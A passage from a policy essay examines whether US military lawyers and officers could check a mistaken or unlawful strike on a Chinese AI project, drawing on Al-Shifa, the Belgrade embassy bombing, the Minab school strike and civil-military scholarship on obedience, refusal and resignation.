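The administration's position rests on Executive Order 14215 of February 2025, which makes the legal opinions of the president and the attorney general "controlling on all employees in the conduct of their official duties". There is a serious case for this. An army can't fight if Southern Command's lawyer thinks a campaign is lawful and Indo-Pacific Command's lawyer doesn't. Voters can hold a president, but not a colonel, responsible for a legal position. Troops also need an answer they can rely on if a prosecutor later investigates them.

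The administration also says that military lawyers were consulted. Charles Young, then the Pentagon's acting general counsel, told senators that an interagency group had worked out the justification for the boat strikes and that uniformed lawyers for the chairman of the Joint Chiefs had taken part. The Pentagon wouldn't say whether the top lawyers of the individual services had also taken part. One retired senior judge advocate told Air & Space Forces Magazine that those lawyers wouldn't expect to, because whom to treat as a terrorist is a policy decision. A defender of the strikes told Fox News that dozens of lawyers had watched the first one.

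Critics reply that lawyers can be present without having any say on the main question. James Baker, a former chief judge of the military's highest court, said at a CNAS event covered by Defense One that he feared judge advocates were giving sound advice on how to strike while the administration used OLC to override them. Former officials argue in *The Caribbean Strikes and the Collapse of Legal Oversight* that the executive order effectively stops Pentagon lawyers from giving an independent view. The order may not go that far. It forbids employees to present a contrary view "as the position of the United States", which a private warning to a commander doesn't do. An executive order also can't repeal the statutes on independent advice, though a cautious judge advocate might still decide not to voice a contrary view.

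The administration's argument is strongest on whether the president may use force, a question on which OLC's view was final in practice long before Trump. It is much weaker on whether a particular building or boat is a lawful target, because that depends on facts OLC's lawyers mostly get from other people. Even if OLC decided that a Chinese superintelligence project was a military objective, someone at the command would still have to establish that a particular building housed it. If the opinion assumed that the Chinese army controlled the site, an analyst who knew otherwise would have to read the opinion to notice the mistake. Keeping OLC's opinions secret therefore does more harm here than the rule that its view prevails.

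### Changes to the legal corps

In February 2025, days after the executive order, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dismissed the judge advocates general of the Army and the Air Force, the two services' top uniformed lawyers. The Navy's post had been vacant since late 2024, with an acting officer filling in, though some reports include it among the dismissals. Hegseth said he wanted lawyers who give "sound constitutional advice" and don't act as "roadblocks". He had argued in a 2024 book that overcautious lawyers held troops back in combat, a complaint many veterans of Iraq and Afghanistan share. CNN later reported that the Army's top lawyer had questioned the legality of some Trump policies before the dismissal. The Air Force post was still empty nine months later.

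Hegseth then had his personal lawyer overhaul how judge advocates advise on the law of armed conflict. The administration also lent military lawyers to other departments, and roughly 600 have worked as immigration judges or federal prosecutors (Ioanes, 2026, *Senate advances effort to investigate use of JAG officers as immigration judges*). In June 2026, Republican lawmakers removed a proposed limit on such postings from a bill (Novelly, 2026, *GOP lawmakers axe provision to limit the use of JAGs*), while a Senate measure would require an investigation. In July, Widmar announced that he would retire nearly a year early, citing personal reasons (Rutledge, 2026, *Senior Military Adviser to Joint Chiefs Is Retiring Earlier Than Expected*).

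None of this abolished the review of targets, and most of the judge advocates who advised on strikes presumably still do. The more likely harm is that they will be less candid. A lawyer who has watched Hegseth dismiss two generals and explain that he didn't want "roadblocks" may raise a doubt more quietly, or only once.

### Changing the plan

That would be a serious loss, because legal review can fix an unlawful plan before anyone has to disobey it. In the earlier example, the order is to bomb a data centre at noon with two hundred people inside. A squadron commander who gets that order an hour before take-off can obey it or risk a court-martial. A judge advocate who reads the plan three days earlier can ask why the attack has to be at noon, and if nobody has a good reason, the planners move it to midnight.

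A lawyer can also ask when anyone last confirmed that the army was using the building, or whether it would be enough to destroy a substation instead of the power station that supplies the city. Such questions are a routine part of the job and don't challenge the commander's authority. The answers can change the attack for every crew, whereas the commander may simply replace a pilot who refuses.

Better timing wouldn't make it lawful to bomb a commercial AI cluster in peacetime. The lawyer reviewing such a strike would have to ask for evidence that the Chinese army was going to use that building or the model inside it. If the lawyer asks early and in writing, an analyst has to look for the evidence while the president can still drop the idea without having to countermand an order.

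## Can refusal stop a strike ordered on false information?

The duty to refuse gives little protection against a strike based on a false report, because officers can act only on what they know, and the law judges them on the information they had or could reasonably have obtained. A strike on a harmless building can therefore be lawful if the commander had good reason to think the enemy's army was using it, and officers who receive the order then have no legal ground to refuse.

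### The Rendulic rule

This principle is named after Lothar Rendulic, a German general whose army retreated across northern Norway in 1944. He expected Soviet troops to pursue him, so he laid waste to the province of Finnmark and forced its people to leave, but the Soviet advance never came. American judges later tried him for the destruction. The Lieber Institute's *Honest Errors, the Rendulic Rule, and Modern Combat Decision-Making* recounts that they considered the situation "as it appeared to the defendant at the time" and ruled that his decision might have been faulty but wasn't criminal, though they imprisoned him for other crimes.

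In *The Rendulic Rule and the Law of Aerial Warfare*, Piątkowski (2013) describes the resulting standard as that of the "reasonable commander", who may rely on intelligence that later turns out to be outdated or false. The rule matters a great deal in air warfare, where commanders can seldom inspect a target themselves. It excuses an honest mistake only if the belief was reasonable and the attackers did everything feasible to verify the target first. A commander who ignores a warning that the intelligence is ten years old has a much weaker claim to the rule's protection.

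Governments get less leeway for mistakes than commanders do. In its 2003 ruling on American attacks on Iranian oil platforms, the International Court of Justice treated the need for self-defence as an objective question, which leaves little room for honest error. If the United States wrongly believed an attack was imminent and bombed a Chinese AI project, it could violate the UN Charter without any officer committing a crime.

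Officers further down the chain of command have even less reason to refuse. Under the High Command ruling, reported in the United Nations War Crimes Commission's *Law-Reports of Trials of War Criminals* (1949), they may presume that an order is legal unless they know otherwise, even when they pass it on. If the target folder falsely lists a building as used by the enemy's army, they have no visible reason to doubt the order.

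### Why most warnings could be false

Even good intelligence agencies would often flag harmless AI projects as dangerous if dangerous ones were rare. Suppose the agencies are watching 1,000 suspected projects, and 20 of them (2 per cent) are about to cross a red line. If the agencies correctly flag 90 per cent of the dangerous projects and wrongly flag 5 per cent of the rest, they flag 18 dangerous projects and 49 harmless ones. Only about 27 per cent of the 67 flagged projects would be real threats.

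The calculation is easier to extend to several flags using odds. Before a project is flagged, the odds that it is dangerous are 20 to 980, or 1 to 49. A dangerous project is 18 times as likely to be flagged as a harmless one (90 per cent divided by 5 per cent), so each independent flag multiplies the odds by 18.

| Evidence about one project | Odds that it is dangerous | Probability |
|---|---|---|
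| No report yet | 1 to 49 | 2% |
| One source flags it | 18 to 49 | 27% |
| A second, independent source also flags it | 324 to 49 | 87% |
| A second, independent source checks and doesn't flag it | About 1.9 to 49 | 4% |
| A second officer reads the first source's report | 18 to 49 | 27% |

Sources are independent in this sense if a mistake by one doesn't make a mistake by the other more likely. A spy inside the company and a satellite measuring the site's power use might be independent, but two agencies that rely on the same spy aren't. If half of the time the second source merely repeats the first, its agreement raises the probability to only about 40 per cent.

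These figures are invented, and the result depends heavily on the first, the proportion of suspected projects that are dangerous, which nobody knows. If it were one in five, a single flag would be correct about 82 per cent of the time.

The last row of the table matters most for refusal. Dozens of people between the president and the crew might approve a strike, but if they all rely on one report, their agreement adds no evidence. An officer who refused without knowing anything more would be just as likely to block a strike on a real threat as a strike on a harmless project. To do better, the officer needs information that whoever wrote the report lacked or ignored.

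### The factory in Sudan

Some officials had doubts of that kind before the United States attacked Al-Shifa, a pharmaceutical factory in Khartoum, on 20 August 1998. Al-Qaeda had bombed the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania thirteen days earlier. President Clinton's advisers believed the factory was involved in making the nerve agent VX, and that al-Qaeda's leader, Osama bin Laden, had a financial link to the factory. Navy cruise missiles destroyed the factory and killed a watchman.

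The evidence about VX came mainly from a soil sample that a CIA agent had collected near the factory. A laboratory found traces in it of EMPTA, a chemical that can be used to make VX. The evidence about bin Laden was weaker still. Salah Idris, a businessman, had bought the factory a few months earlier, and American officials learned this only after destroying it.

Mary McCarthy, the senior intelligence official on the National Security Council staff, warned national security adviser Sandy Berger before the strike that bin Laden's link to the factory was uncertain. She thought the government needed much better intelligence before it considered an attack, according to the 9/11 Commission's 2004 report. James Risen reported in The New York Times in 1999 that the State Department's intelligence analysts also found the evidence weak, and that doubters at the CIA included Jack Downing, who ran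 its clandestine service. Attorney General Janet Reno wanted to give the FBI more time to gather evidence, according to Seymour Hersh in The New Yorker.

The White House kept the plan from most senior officers. By Hersh's account, the heads of the armed services learned of it only shortly before the attack. According to Risen, they and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, General Hugh Shelton, objected to another proposed target in Sudan, a tannery that bin Laden was thought to own. Clinton removed the tannery from the list hours before the attack. The sailors who launched the missiles had the factory's coordinates but could not assess a soil sample.

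A chemist working for Idris later found no EMPTA in samples from the ruins, and in 1999 the US government unfroze Idris's bank accounts. Clinton and Berger continued to defend the strike. Berger told the 9/11 Commission that he had worried about what would happen if the US spared the factory and terrorists then released nerve gas in the New York subway. The commission noted that no independent evidence had emerged to support the CIA's assessment.

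Berger's reasoning would be just as tempting if the target were an AI project, because a president who held back could be blamed for a catastrophe. But it leaves out how likely the threat is. Officials in Washington with access to the intelligence questioned that likelihood, and even they failed to stop the strike.

### The embassy in Belgrade

On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air war against Yugoslavia, an American B-2 bomber dropped five satellite-guided bombs on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three Chinese journalists. The United States said it had meant to hit the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency a few hundred metres away. China has never accepted this explanation. The Observer reported in October 1999 that NATO had bombed the embassy deliberately, which American officials denied.

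CIA director George Tenet gave Congress the official account that July. The CIA had proposed the target, the only one it nominated in the war. An officer there had the arms agency's street address and tried to find the building on a map by comparing house numbers on parallel streets. This imprecise method led him to the wrong building. Military databases should have revealed the mistake, but they still listed the embassy at the address it had left in 1996. Later reviewers relied on the same databases, so they couldn't independently check the location.

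One intelligence analyst had earlier information about where the arms agency was and suspected that planners had picked the wrong building, though he didn't know it was an embassy. He raised this with colleagues and with the military task force in Naples. On the day of the strike, he learned that the building was on that night's target list and called Naples again. His warning never reached anyone who both understood it and could cancel the mission.

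The bomber's crew hit the building they were ordered to hit. In 2000, a committee advising the prosecutor of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal concluded that the crew bore no responsibility for being given the wrong target. The committee also thought senior leaders should not be held criminally responsible, because another agency had given them false information. This is essentially the Rendulic rule, and under it nobody in the military chain of command was criminally responsible in this case.

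### The school in Minab

American forces made a similar mistake, with far worse results, on 28 February 2026, the first day of the Iran war. Their Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern town of Minab during lessons. The local prosecutor's final count was 156 dead, including 120 pupils and 26 teachers, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026).

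The school stood beside a Revolutionary Guard naval base and had once been part of it. The New York Times (2026) found from satellite images that the Iranians had fenced the building off from the base between 2013 and 2016. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that an outdoor play area was visible on Google Earth as early as 2017. But according to the military's preliminary findings, a Defense Intelligence Agency database still listed the building as part of the base, and US Central Command took the coordinates from it.

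The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) says three sources told CNN that officials ignored repeated alerts to re-verify old intelligence, for the sake of "expediency". The alerts came from the software that the Pentagon uses to develop targets. Human reviewers would also have looked at the target a day or two before the strike. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* explains that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt it unless they compared old and new satellite images.

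Accounts of AI's role in the strike differ. Semafor's sources blamed people, while Bloomberg reported that the Pentagon's unreleased review cites overreliance on AI along with outdated images and staff cuts, according to Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*. Both accounts could be right, because people decide how much to rely on AI.

In September, a UN fact-finding mission concluded that the school building was "the intended point of impact". *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (YAC News, 2026) reports that, by the mission's account, the second missile struck the upper floor, where children had gone after the first one hit. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack, but it didn't claim that anyone knew the building was a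 school. *UN Report* (Anzalone, 2026) quotes the mission's finding that the United States acted with "the requisite mental element of recklessness" because it failed to verify the target properly. The State Department said it didn't consider the report credible.

The finding of recklessness is legally contestable. *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran* (Rona, 2026) says the mission could have argued its case more convincingly. The Yugoslavia tribunal accepted recklessness as enough for the crime of attacking civilians, but the Rome Statute generally requires intent and knowledge. The case that the United States broke its duty to take precautions is stronger, and Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argued that it had done so within two weeks of the strike. The Rendulic rule protects reasonable reliance on a file, but ignoring repeated alerts that the file was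 old would be hard to call reasonable.

The Pentagon has been slow to explain what happened. President Trump first blamed Iran, but by June he was saying, "Nobody did that on purpose." *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that in May Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, acknowledged that the military's inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile. According to Egypt Independent, members of Congress said that a general from outside Central Command had submitted an initial report in April and that Central Command then held on to it. In mid-October, Bloomberg reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's advisers had told staff to withhold the findings until after the November elections.

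Even if the UN mission is right that the attack was a war crime, the crew who launched the missiles had no apparent way to know it. They fired at coordinates from a ship or submarine, and nothing made public so far suggests that they knew about the school or the ignored alerts. A strike can therefore be both mistaken and criminal even when the people who carry it out have no reason to refuse.

### Arkhipov and Petrov

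Many people credit two Soviet officers, Vasili Arkhipov and Stanislav Petrov, with preventing nuclear war. Neither man disobeyed an order, so their cases don't show that refusal can stop a mistaken attack. Both were also in a much better position to notice a mistake than a missile crew would be.

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Arkhipov was aboard the Soviet submarine B-59 while American ships dropped practice depth charges to make it surface. The crew had been out of contact with Moscow for two days, the temperature on board had reached 45°C, and many of the men thought the Americans were trying to sink them. The submarine carried nuclear torpedoes, and its officers had authority to use them. Leys writes in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, International Crises, and Anticipatory Self-Defense* that Arkhipov withheld his consent because he believed the Americans weren't attacking, so a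 launch wouldn't be self-defence. Soviet procedure required his consent, so the launch couldn't go ahead. Historians rely on recollections from decades later and disagree about how close the submarine came to firing.

Petrov was the duty officer at a Soviet early-warning centre on 26 September 1983, when its satellite system reported one American missile launch and then four more. He told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He reasoned that the United States wouldn't begin a nuclear war with only five missiles, and he knew that the satellite system was new and unreliable. Ground radars, which could detect missiles only later in their flight, picked up nothing. The satellite system had registered sunlight reflecting off clouds as launches. Soviet leaders might not have retaliated even if Petrov had reported the launches as real, but he kept a false warning from reaching them during a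 very tense period.

The radars were the kind of independent second source required in the earlier calculation, and they detected nothing, which made it much less likely that an attack was under way. Arkhipov also had direct evidence, because he was inside the submarine that the Americans were supposedly trying to sink. Both men had a say before anyone decided to attack, since Arkhipov's consent was necessary and Petrov's job was to judge whether the alarm was real. A squadron commander ordered to bomb a data centre has neither a formal veto nor responsibility for judging the intelligence.

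### Would anyone notice a mistake about an AI project?

Whether refusal could stop such a strike would depend on what the mistake was about. An error in location, like the one in Belgrade, would be the easiest to catch. Large data centres are hard to confuse with embassies or schools because they have rows of cooling equipment and their own substations. Many belong to companies with public addresses, and planners would have plenty of recent satellite images. If the coordinates in a target folder pointed to an ordinary office block, a careful planner might notice, and so might a pilot with a clear view, but a submarine crew firing from hundreds of kilometres away probably wouldn't.

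Mistakes about who uses the building would be much harder to notice. The Minab school had a playground, but nothing outside a data centre shows who its customers are. Chinese AI companies leave some public traces, such as published models, job advertisements and power contracts, which can help analysts test an agency's claims. But a secret military project would try to hide such traces, so their absence wouldn't prove much about whether the building housed one.

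The crew would find it almost impossible to detect a false claim about what a model can do. "This cluster is weeks away from superintelligence" is a prediction about software, and even the engineers training the model might disagree about it. The evidence would probably consist of intercepted messages, stolen test results or an informant's opinion. A general with thirty years' experience of air warfare would usually be no better than the president at judging such evidence. The strike could also destroy the proof that the claim was false, so the dispute might never be settled, as with Al-Shifa.

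Analysts' use of AI could make these errors harder to catch. If two agencies ask the same language model to summarise the same intercepts, both summaries may contain the same misreading, and the president will hear that two agencies agree. The false report about nuclear parts on a Chinese ship in the spring of 2026 shows how readily the military can act on one such summary. Using different models would not help if the intercepts themselves were misleading, because both agencies would still be relying on the same source.

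A large AI training run takes weeks or months, so there should usually be time to look for a second source, whereas Petrov had only minutes. But a government that fears being too late may treat every week of checking as a risk. Officials and planners would also have most of that time, because the crew might get the order only hours before take-off.

Officers would have a better chance of noticing a mistake if the target folder said when the target was last confirmed, named each independent source and recorded any analyst's disagreement. The planners of the Belgrade strike would then have seen that somebody thought they had the wrong building. A single analyst's doubt wouldn't normally make an order unlawful, but it would give a commander a specific question to ask the intelligence agencies before the aircraft took off.

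## What may an officer do about a lawful order that seems wrong?

An officer who thinks a lawful order is a terrible mistake may argue against it, object in writing, or ask to be reassigned or to leave the service, but may not refuse it. Most American scholars of civil-military relations think this rule is right. A minority think an officer should sometimes refuse anyway and accept the punishment. The disagreement matters for AI data centres because many orders to bomb one would be lawful, or would look lawful to the people who received them. A general might be sure that a strike would start a war with China and still have no legal grounds to refuse.

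### Why obey a bad order?

The classic case for obedience is in *The Soldier and the State*, which the political scientist Samuel Huntington published in 1957. Huntington saw officers as professionals with their own expertise, like doctors. He wanted politicians to leave military matters to officers and officers to stay out of politics in return, an arrangement he called "objective control". He ranked loyalty and obedience as the highest military virtues because he thought an army would be useless to any government if each officer decided which orders deserved obedience. An officer could object on military or legal grounds, but Huntington thought private conscience would only rarely justify disobedience.

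Peter Feaver, a political scientist at Duke University, reaches a similar conclusion from democratic theory. In *Armed Servants* (2003) he treats elected leaders as employers, and the armed forces as employees who often know more about the job. A general may be better than the president at estimating how many aircraft a raid would lose. But how much risk the country should run depends on what its people value, and they chose the president to decide that. Civilians therefore have what Feaver calls "the right to be wrong". Good Authority's *What should U.S. military leaders do* concludes that officers should give candid advice in private and, once the president decides, carry out the decision without complaint, even if they think it could endanger the country.

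Eliot Cohen, a historian of strategy, gives officers a more active role. His *Supreme Command* (2002) studies Lincoln, Clemenceau, Churchill and Ben-Gurion, who all questioned their generals closely and expected them to argue back. Cohen calls this an "unequal dialogue" because both sides speak bluntly but only the civilian decides.

All three would have a general warn the president that bombing a Chinese AI project could lead to nuclear war, and then carry out the order. That is hard to accept because nobody could undo the mistake if the president was wrong. Voters can punish a president for a bad war, but they would be too late if the war turned nuclear within days. Still, a general who refused could make an equally irreversible mistake. If the president was right that China was about to gain a decisive weapon, the refusal might leave the United States unable to defend itself.

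### Milburn's case for disobedience

Andrew Milburn, then a Marine lieutenant colonel, rejected the traditional view in *Breaking Ranks*, a military journal article (Milburn, 2010). He argued that an officer must disobey even a lawful order if it is immoral. He considered an order immoral if it was likely to harm the nation, the armed forces or the officer's subordinates, unless its likely benefits clearly outweighed the harm.

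Milburn based this partly on the officer's oath, which contains no promise to obey, and on the services' lists of core values, none of which includes obedience. His better argument was that the other checks on a president can fail. Congress hadn't declared war since the Second World War, and courts often rule only after the damage is done. He saw little sense in forbidding an officer to prevent a calamity that no one else could. He also thought Cohen's theory relied too much on leaders as able as Lincoln and Churchill. His main example was the American decision in 2003 to disband Iraq's army, which put thousands of armed and angry men out of work. He asked why the generals shouldn't have refused if the consequences were predictable.

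Milburn insisted that officers who disobey an order should do so openly. He surveyed 20 officers at the Marine Corps War College, and all of them said they would disobey a lawful order in some circumstances. But a third preferred indirect methods, such as leaking to journalists or "slow-rolling", which means carrying out an order as slowly as possible. Milburn thought this dishonest. The officer might be wrong, and others couldn't correct the mistake if they didn't know about the disagreement.

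The historian Richard Kohn called the article "an attack on military professionalism". Milburn answered in War on the Rocks' *When Not to Obey Orders* that officers who followed their consciences would still face punishment, so they wouldn't disobey lightly. He also described disobeying orders himself. In Mogadishu he had his platoon hand out food despite a ban on giving anything to local people. Years later, he sent Americans into Libya against orders because he saw no other way to guide evacuees through the chaos at Tripoli's airport.

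Cohn, Margulies and Robinson (2019), in *What Discord Follows*, accept that officers may depart from an instruction if that is the only way to achieve its purpose, as armed forces expect them to. They also accept that conscience must outweigh a lawful order at some point, though they don't think anyone can say exactly where. But they object to officers who disobey because they think the policy itself is wrong. They argue that nothing in the Constitution or the oath lets officers overrule civilians on policy, and that an officer who claims that power treats the votes of everyone outside the armed forces as worth less.

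This is a strong reply. In the cases Milburn describes from his own career, he changed how he carried out a mission and didn't try to stop it. A general who refused to bomb a data centre because the war would be a disaster would be rejecting the mission itself. Milburn's definition of "immoral" adds to the problem. It amounts to weighing harms against benefits, so whether the strike went ahead would depend on which general was in command. A general who thought superintelligence was decades away would find the strike immoral, while one who expected it within weeks might think it immoral to wait.

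### Braver's narrower test

Soldiers get contradictory guidance about lawful orders they think are immoral. Army doctrine tells them to "reject and report illegal, unethical, or immoral orders", a line quoted in Global Military Justice Reform's *Another must read from Dan Maurer* (2024). But in *Avoiding Praetorianism in Civil-Military Relations* (2025), Kori Schake, a defence scholar at the American Enterprise Institute, calls it a popular myth that soldiers can refuse an order because it is immoral. She says an officer who receives a lawful order can only obey it or resign. She is right about the law, and a soldier who followed the doctrine and rejected a lawful order as immoral could be court-martialled.

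Joshua Braver, a law professor at the University of Wisconsin, has tried to reconcile the two. His research began in the summer of 2020, when the government was considering using troops against civil unrest, according to WisBlawg's *Joshua Braver Examines When Military Officers Should Disobey Orders* (2026). He noticed that General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, seemed to treat the oath to the Constitution as a reason to disobey even a lawful order. On the podcast Wisconsin Law in Action (2026), Braver called this "a paradox or maybe just nonsense for us as lawyers". He then spent six months doing fieldwork at a military college, interviewed the people who write Army doctrine, and found that the idea had support well beyond Milley.

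Braver thinks the officers who hold this view are too ready to refuse. He argues that they should disobey only orders that are illegal or *manifestly* unethical, report the refusal to their superiors at once, and risk punishment for it. By "unethical" he means contrary to the ethics of the military profession, so an officer's private moral beliefs wouldn't justify refusing. Because the officer reports the refusal, the president can still reconsider the order or find somebody else to carry it out.

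Braver's test is much safer than Milburn's rule, but it would seldom cover a strike on an AI project. Officers have no special expertise in AI, and if the experts disagree about the threat, a strike to prevent it can hardly be manifestly unethical. The test might apply if a president admitted in front of the generals that the raid was meant to win an election, because using the armed forces to benefit a party violates their professional ethics, whatever the target.

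### Putting the objection on record

In *The Discipline of Refusal*, Kurt Shulkitas (2026) proposes a duty he calls "deliberative friction". An officer with a credible constitutional concern about a lawful order would submit the concern in writing to the commander and send a copy to an inspector general, an official who investigates misconduct. The commander would have to record a decision on the concern, but could continue the operation in the meantime.

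He is mainly worried about a series of lawful acts that together cripple an institution such as Congress or the courts. One officer may see only a small part of that pattern, while an inspector general with reports from twenty officers might see all of it. The proposal also allows for officers who are wrong, since a mistaken objection creates some paperwork, while a refusal could lose a battle. Federal law already forbids reprisals against service members for lawful reports to inspectors general or Congress.

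An inspector general might not open a report about a strike on a data centre until after the missiles had landed, and could do little even if it arrived earlier. President Trump also dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general in January 2025, along with more than a dozen others, so officers may doubt that the office is independent. A written objection would be more useful during the weeks of planning. Shulkitas limits the duty he describes to constitutional concerns, but a planner could use the same method to record that the case against a Chinese AI company rested on a single informant. The next general to read the plan would at least know about the weakness.

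*The Generals' Constitution in Extremis* (Maurer, 2025) proposes a law for the most senior officers, meant for cases in which a president turns the armed forces on Americans. If a president insisted on an apparently unlawful or unconstitutional order after hearing the officer's advice, or refused to hear it, the officer would have to tell the leaders of the armed services committees in Congress. The law would also protect the pension of an officer who resigned in protest on constitutional grounds. Committee leaders could telephone the president or go to the press, so an early report about a planned strike abroad might have some effect. But the law wouldn't help a general who thought a strike was lawful but foolish.

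### When harmful orders are lawful

These proposals all assume that "lawful" is a reasonably good guide to what officers should obey. In *The Soldier in the Illiberal State is a Professional Dead End* (2025), Carrie Lee, a scholar of civil-military relations, explains how that assumption can fail. Medicine and law require their members to refuse unethical work even when a client wants it, but the dominant view among officers is that they must obey a lawful order even if it violates their professional ethics. Lee argues that the military profession is therefore only as legitimate as the government it serves. Elected leaders who dismantle a democracy today usually do it by lawful means, so an officer could obey every lawful order and still help to destroy the system the oath is meant to protect.

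Lee would still reserve outright disobedience for orders that are in fact unlawful, because she thinks it damages democracy more than any other form of resistance. She wants senior officers to decide in advance what they won't take part in, discuss it with people who will hold them to it, and reconsider the custom against resigning in public. Without that preparation, she says, people gradually come to do things they would once have rejected and justify them afterwards. The admiral at Indo-Pacific Command could follow her advice by deciding now how much evidence would justify a strike on a Chinese AI project, before a president calls to say there are only days left.

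Schake writes that if a lawful order corrodes democracy, Congress and the courts should make it unlawful. This is a good answer to a policy that lasts for months, such as keeping troops in American cities, but it doesn't help with a secret raid finished overnight, because Congress wouldn't learn of it in time to prohibit it.

### Why American generals rarely resign in protest

General Ronald Fogleman, the Air Force chief of staff, is the usual example of an American general who resigned on principle, but he denied doing so. A truck bomb had killed 19 American airmen at the Khobar Towers barracks in Saudi Arabia in June 1996. Fogleman believed that the commander there, Brigadier General Terryl Schwalier, had done what anyone could reasonably expect to protect them. Defense Secretary William Cohen decided to block Schwalier's promotion anyway. Fogleman asked to retire in July 1997, days before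 Cohen announced the decision and a year before his own term was due to end.

He left quietly and didn't campaign against the decision. In a later interview with Richard Kohn, he said he had lost confidence in the leaders he served and no longer thought they valued his advice. He hadn't wanted his departure to look like an attempt to pressure Cohen. His departure had no effect on the decision, and Schwalier never got his second star.

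Fogleman's caution reflects a widely held view among American officers. Milburn quotes Kohn and General Richard Myers, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs, as writing that the United States has "no tradition of military resignation" and that there is good reason for this. A general who can threaten to resign can pressure an elected president, especially when the public trusts generals more than politicians. Presidents who feared such threats would choose generals for their political loyalty. A general who resigns to avoid a war is also using a privilege that junior soldiers don't have. Lee adds that, according to research, public resignations barely change public opinion.

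Some writers would still like to see more resignations. The Strategy Bridge's *Exit as Voice* (2020) argues that generals who stay silent in outrageous circumstances teach their troops that only other people have to make sacrifices. Lee thinks a public resignation could act as whistle-blowing when the Pentagon tells Congress and the press very little. This would help if a president were secretly preparing to attack a Chinese AI project. A combatant commander who suddenly resigned would attract the attention of reporters and senators even without revealing anything classified. But Beijing would notice too, and might prepare for an attack or strike first.

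### The advice to retire

Brigadier General Eric Widmar reportedly advised General Dan Caine, the current chairman, that commanders who conclude an order is unlawful should consider asking to retire, a version of Fogleman's choice. According to CNN's Bertrand and Cohen, Widmar added that they shouldn't pick a fight to get themselves fired or resign in protest, which people might see as a political act.

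Maurer objected that this misunderstands the duty. An officer who is confident that an order is unlawful, and can't persuade the superior to change it, has to disobey and report it. Retiring leaves the order in place for a successor to carry out. It may also keep the officer quiet for life, because retired officers remain subject to military law, which punishes some speech that the Constitution protects for other citizens. A former senior defence official called Widmar's advice "very safe" in the current political environment, but not necessarily right.

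The advice to leave has some merit in other cases. An official familiar with military legal practice told CNN that lawyers quite often suggest it to people who are uncomfortable with what they have to do. Feaver and Heidi Urben, a former Army intelligence officer, had written that September that "quiet quitting" lets officers with professional objections leave without challenging civilian control. But they were discussing objections to policy, and they also wanted officers to speak up for the profession's values and be willing to lose their jobs for it. Widmar reportedly took advice that is sensible for lawful orders and applied it to unlawful ones, which the law requires officers to refuse.

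Officers who retire early, even over a lawful order, remove themselves from the dialogue with civilian leaders (Defense One, 2025). Admiral Alvin Holsey, the head of Southern Command, retired early after reportedly raising concerns about the boat strikes, and the strikes continued.

### What each choice costs and changes

*Defining the Civil-Military Relations Norm in American National Security Law and Practice* (Maurer, 2026) distinguishes disobedience that is a crime from conduct that only breaks a professional norm. Of the choices below, only refusing a lawful order is a crime in itself.

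| Choice | Cost to the officer | Effect on the order |
|---|---|---|
| Private advice | Usually small, though a leader who dislikes it may stop asking | Can change or prevent the order |
| Written objection | Possible harm to the officer's career, despite the law against reprisals | None directly, but other people may read it and intervene |
| Request for reassignment | Possible loss of a command or promotion, and superiors may say no | Someone else carries it out |
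| Retirement | The rest of a career, though eligible officers keep their pensions | A successor carries it out |
| Resignation in protest | The same, plus public attacks and possible prosecution for contemptuous words about the president | A successor carries it out, perhaps after a delay and a public argument |
| Refusal | A court-martial, with up to five years' confinement in peacetime | Delays it until a replacement obeys, or longer if many officers refuse |

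Not every officer has all these choices. A combatant commander may have weeks to argue with the president about a strike, while a squadron commander may get the order on the afternoon of the strike. Asking to retire wouldn't help the squadron commander, because officers must obey lawful orders until their retirement takes effect. Many squadron commanders also haven't served the twenty years they normally need for a pension.

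Officers also slow-roll orders, which the table leaves out because no rule permits it. CNAS's *A Rorschach Test for Civil-Military Relations* (2017) described military leaders who answered some of Trump's early demands with "something in between a yes and a no". The Washington Examiner's *No, Trump is not creating a civil-military crisis* counts slow-rolling among the subterfuges that bureaucracies use against a president's policies. Slow-rolling could delay an attack on a data centre for longer than an honest refusal would, since a president can quickly replace a general who refuses but may not notice one who stalls. It would also deceive the president about what the armed forces were ready to do, which is dangerous in a confrontation with China. A planner who falsely claims that the bombers need repairs is slow-rolling, but one who openly asks for two more days to confirm who uses the building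 is not.

### "Can we?" and "should we?"

Officers risk little by giving private advice, and it can stop a strike before anyone has to refuse it, so it matters a lot what generals think they may advise on. In June 2026 Caine told graduates of the National Defense University that military leaders answer the question "can we do this?" He ruled out "should we do this?", saying "we don't do that in our business." But the university's *2026 Graduation Ceremonies* (2026) quotes him telling the graduates that they owed leaders "clarity and understanding" of the risks of using force.

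Caine's restraint follows from Huntington's theory, and it protects a president's right to decide. It may also help a chairman keep the president's trust, and so the chance to advise at all. Critics think he is too restrained. In May, lawmakers questioned him and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the Iran war. AlterNet's *Military experts fear top general is ceding key strategy to Trump* (2026) relays a New York Times report that some experts worried he was leaving basic questions of strategy to Trump. In *When Staying in the Room Stops Being Enough*, O'Neill (2026) writes that Caine warned Trump about the war's risks but tempered his advice, and questions how much Caine's access was worth.

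Maurer answered Caine in Just Security's *Can We Do This?* (2026). He agrees that civilians must decide whether to go to war and for what purpose. But he argues that legality belongs to the "can we" question, because military planners already treat the law as a limit on operations, much like a shortage of ammunition. In his view, a general who says "we can do this" about an unlawful attack has given the wrong answer. Maurer also thinks senior officers should help with some "should we" questions, since federal law makes them advisers on strategy as well as tactics. After the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, President Kennedy told the Joint Chiefs that he regarded them as "more than military men" and wanted their help fitting military needs into the wider situation.

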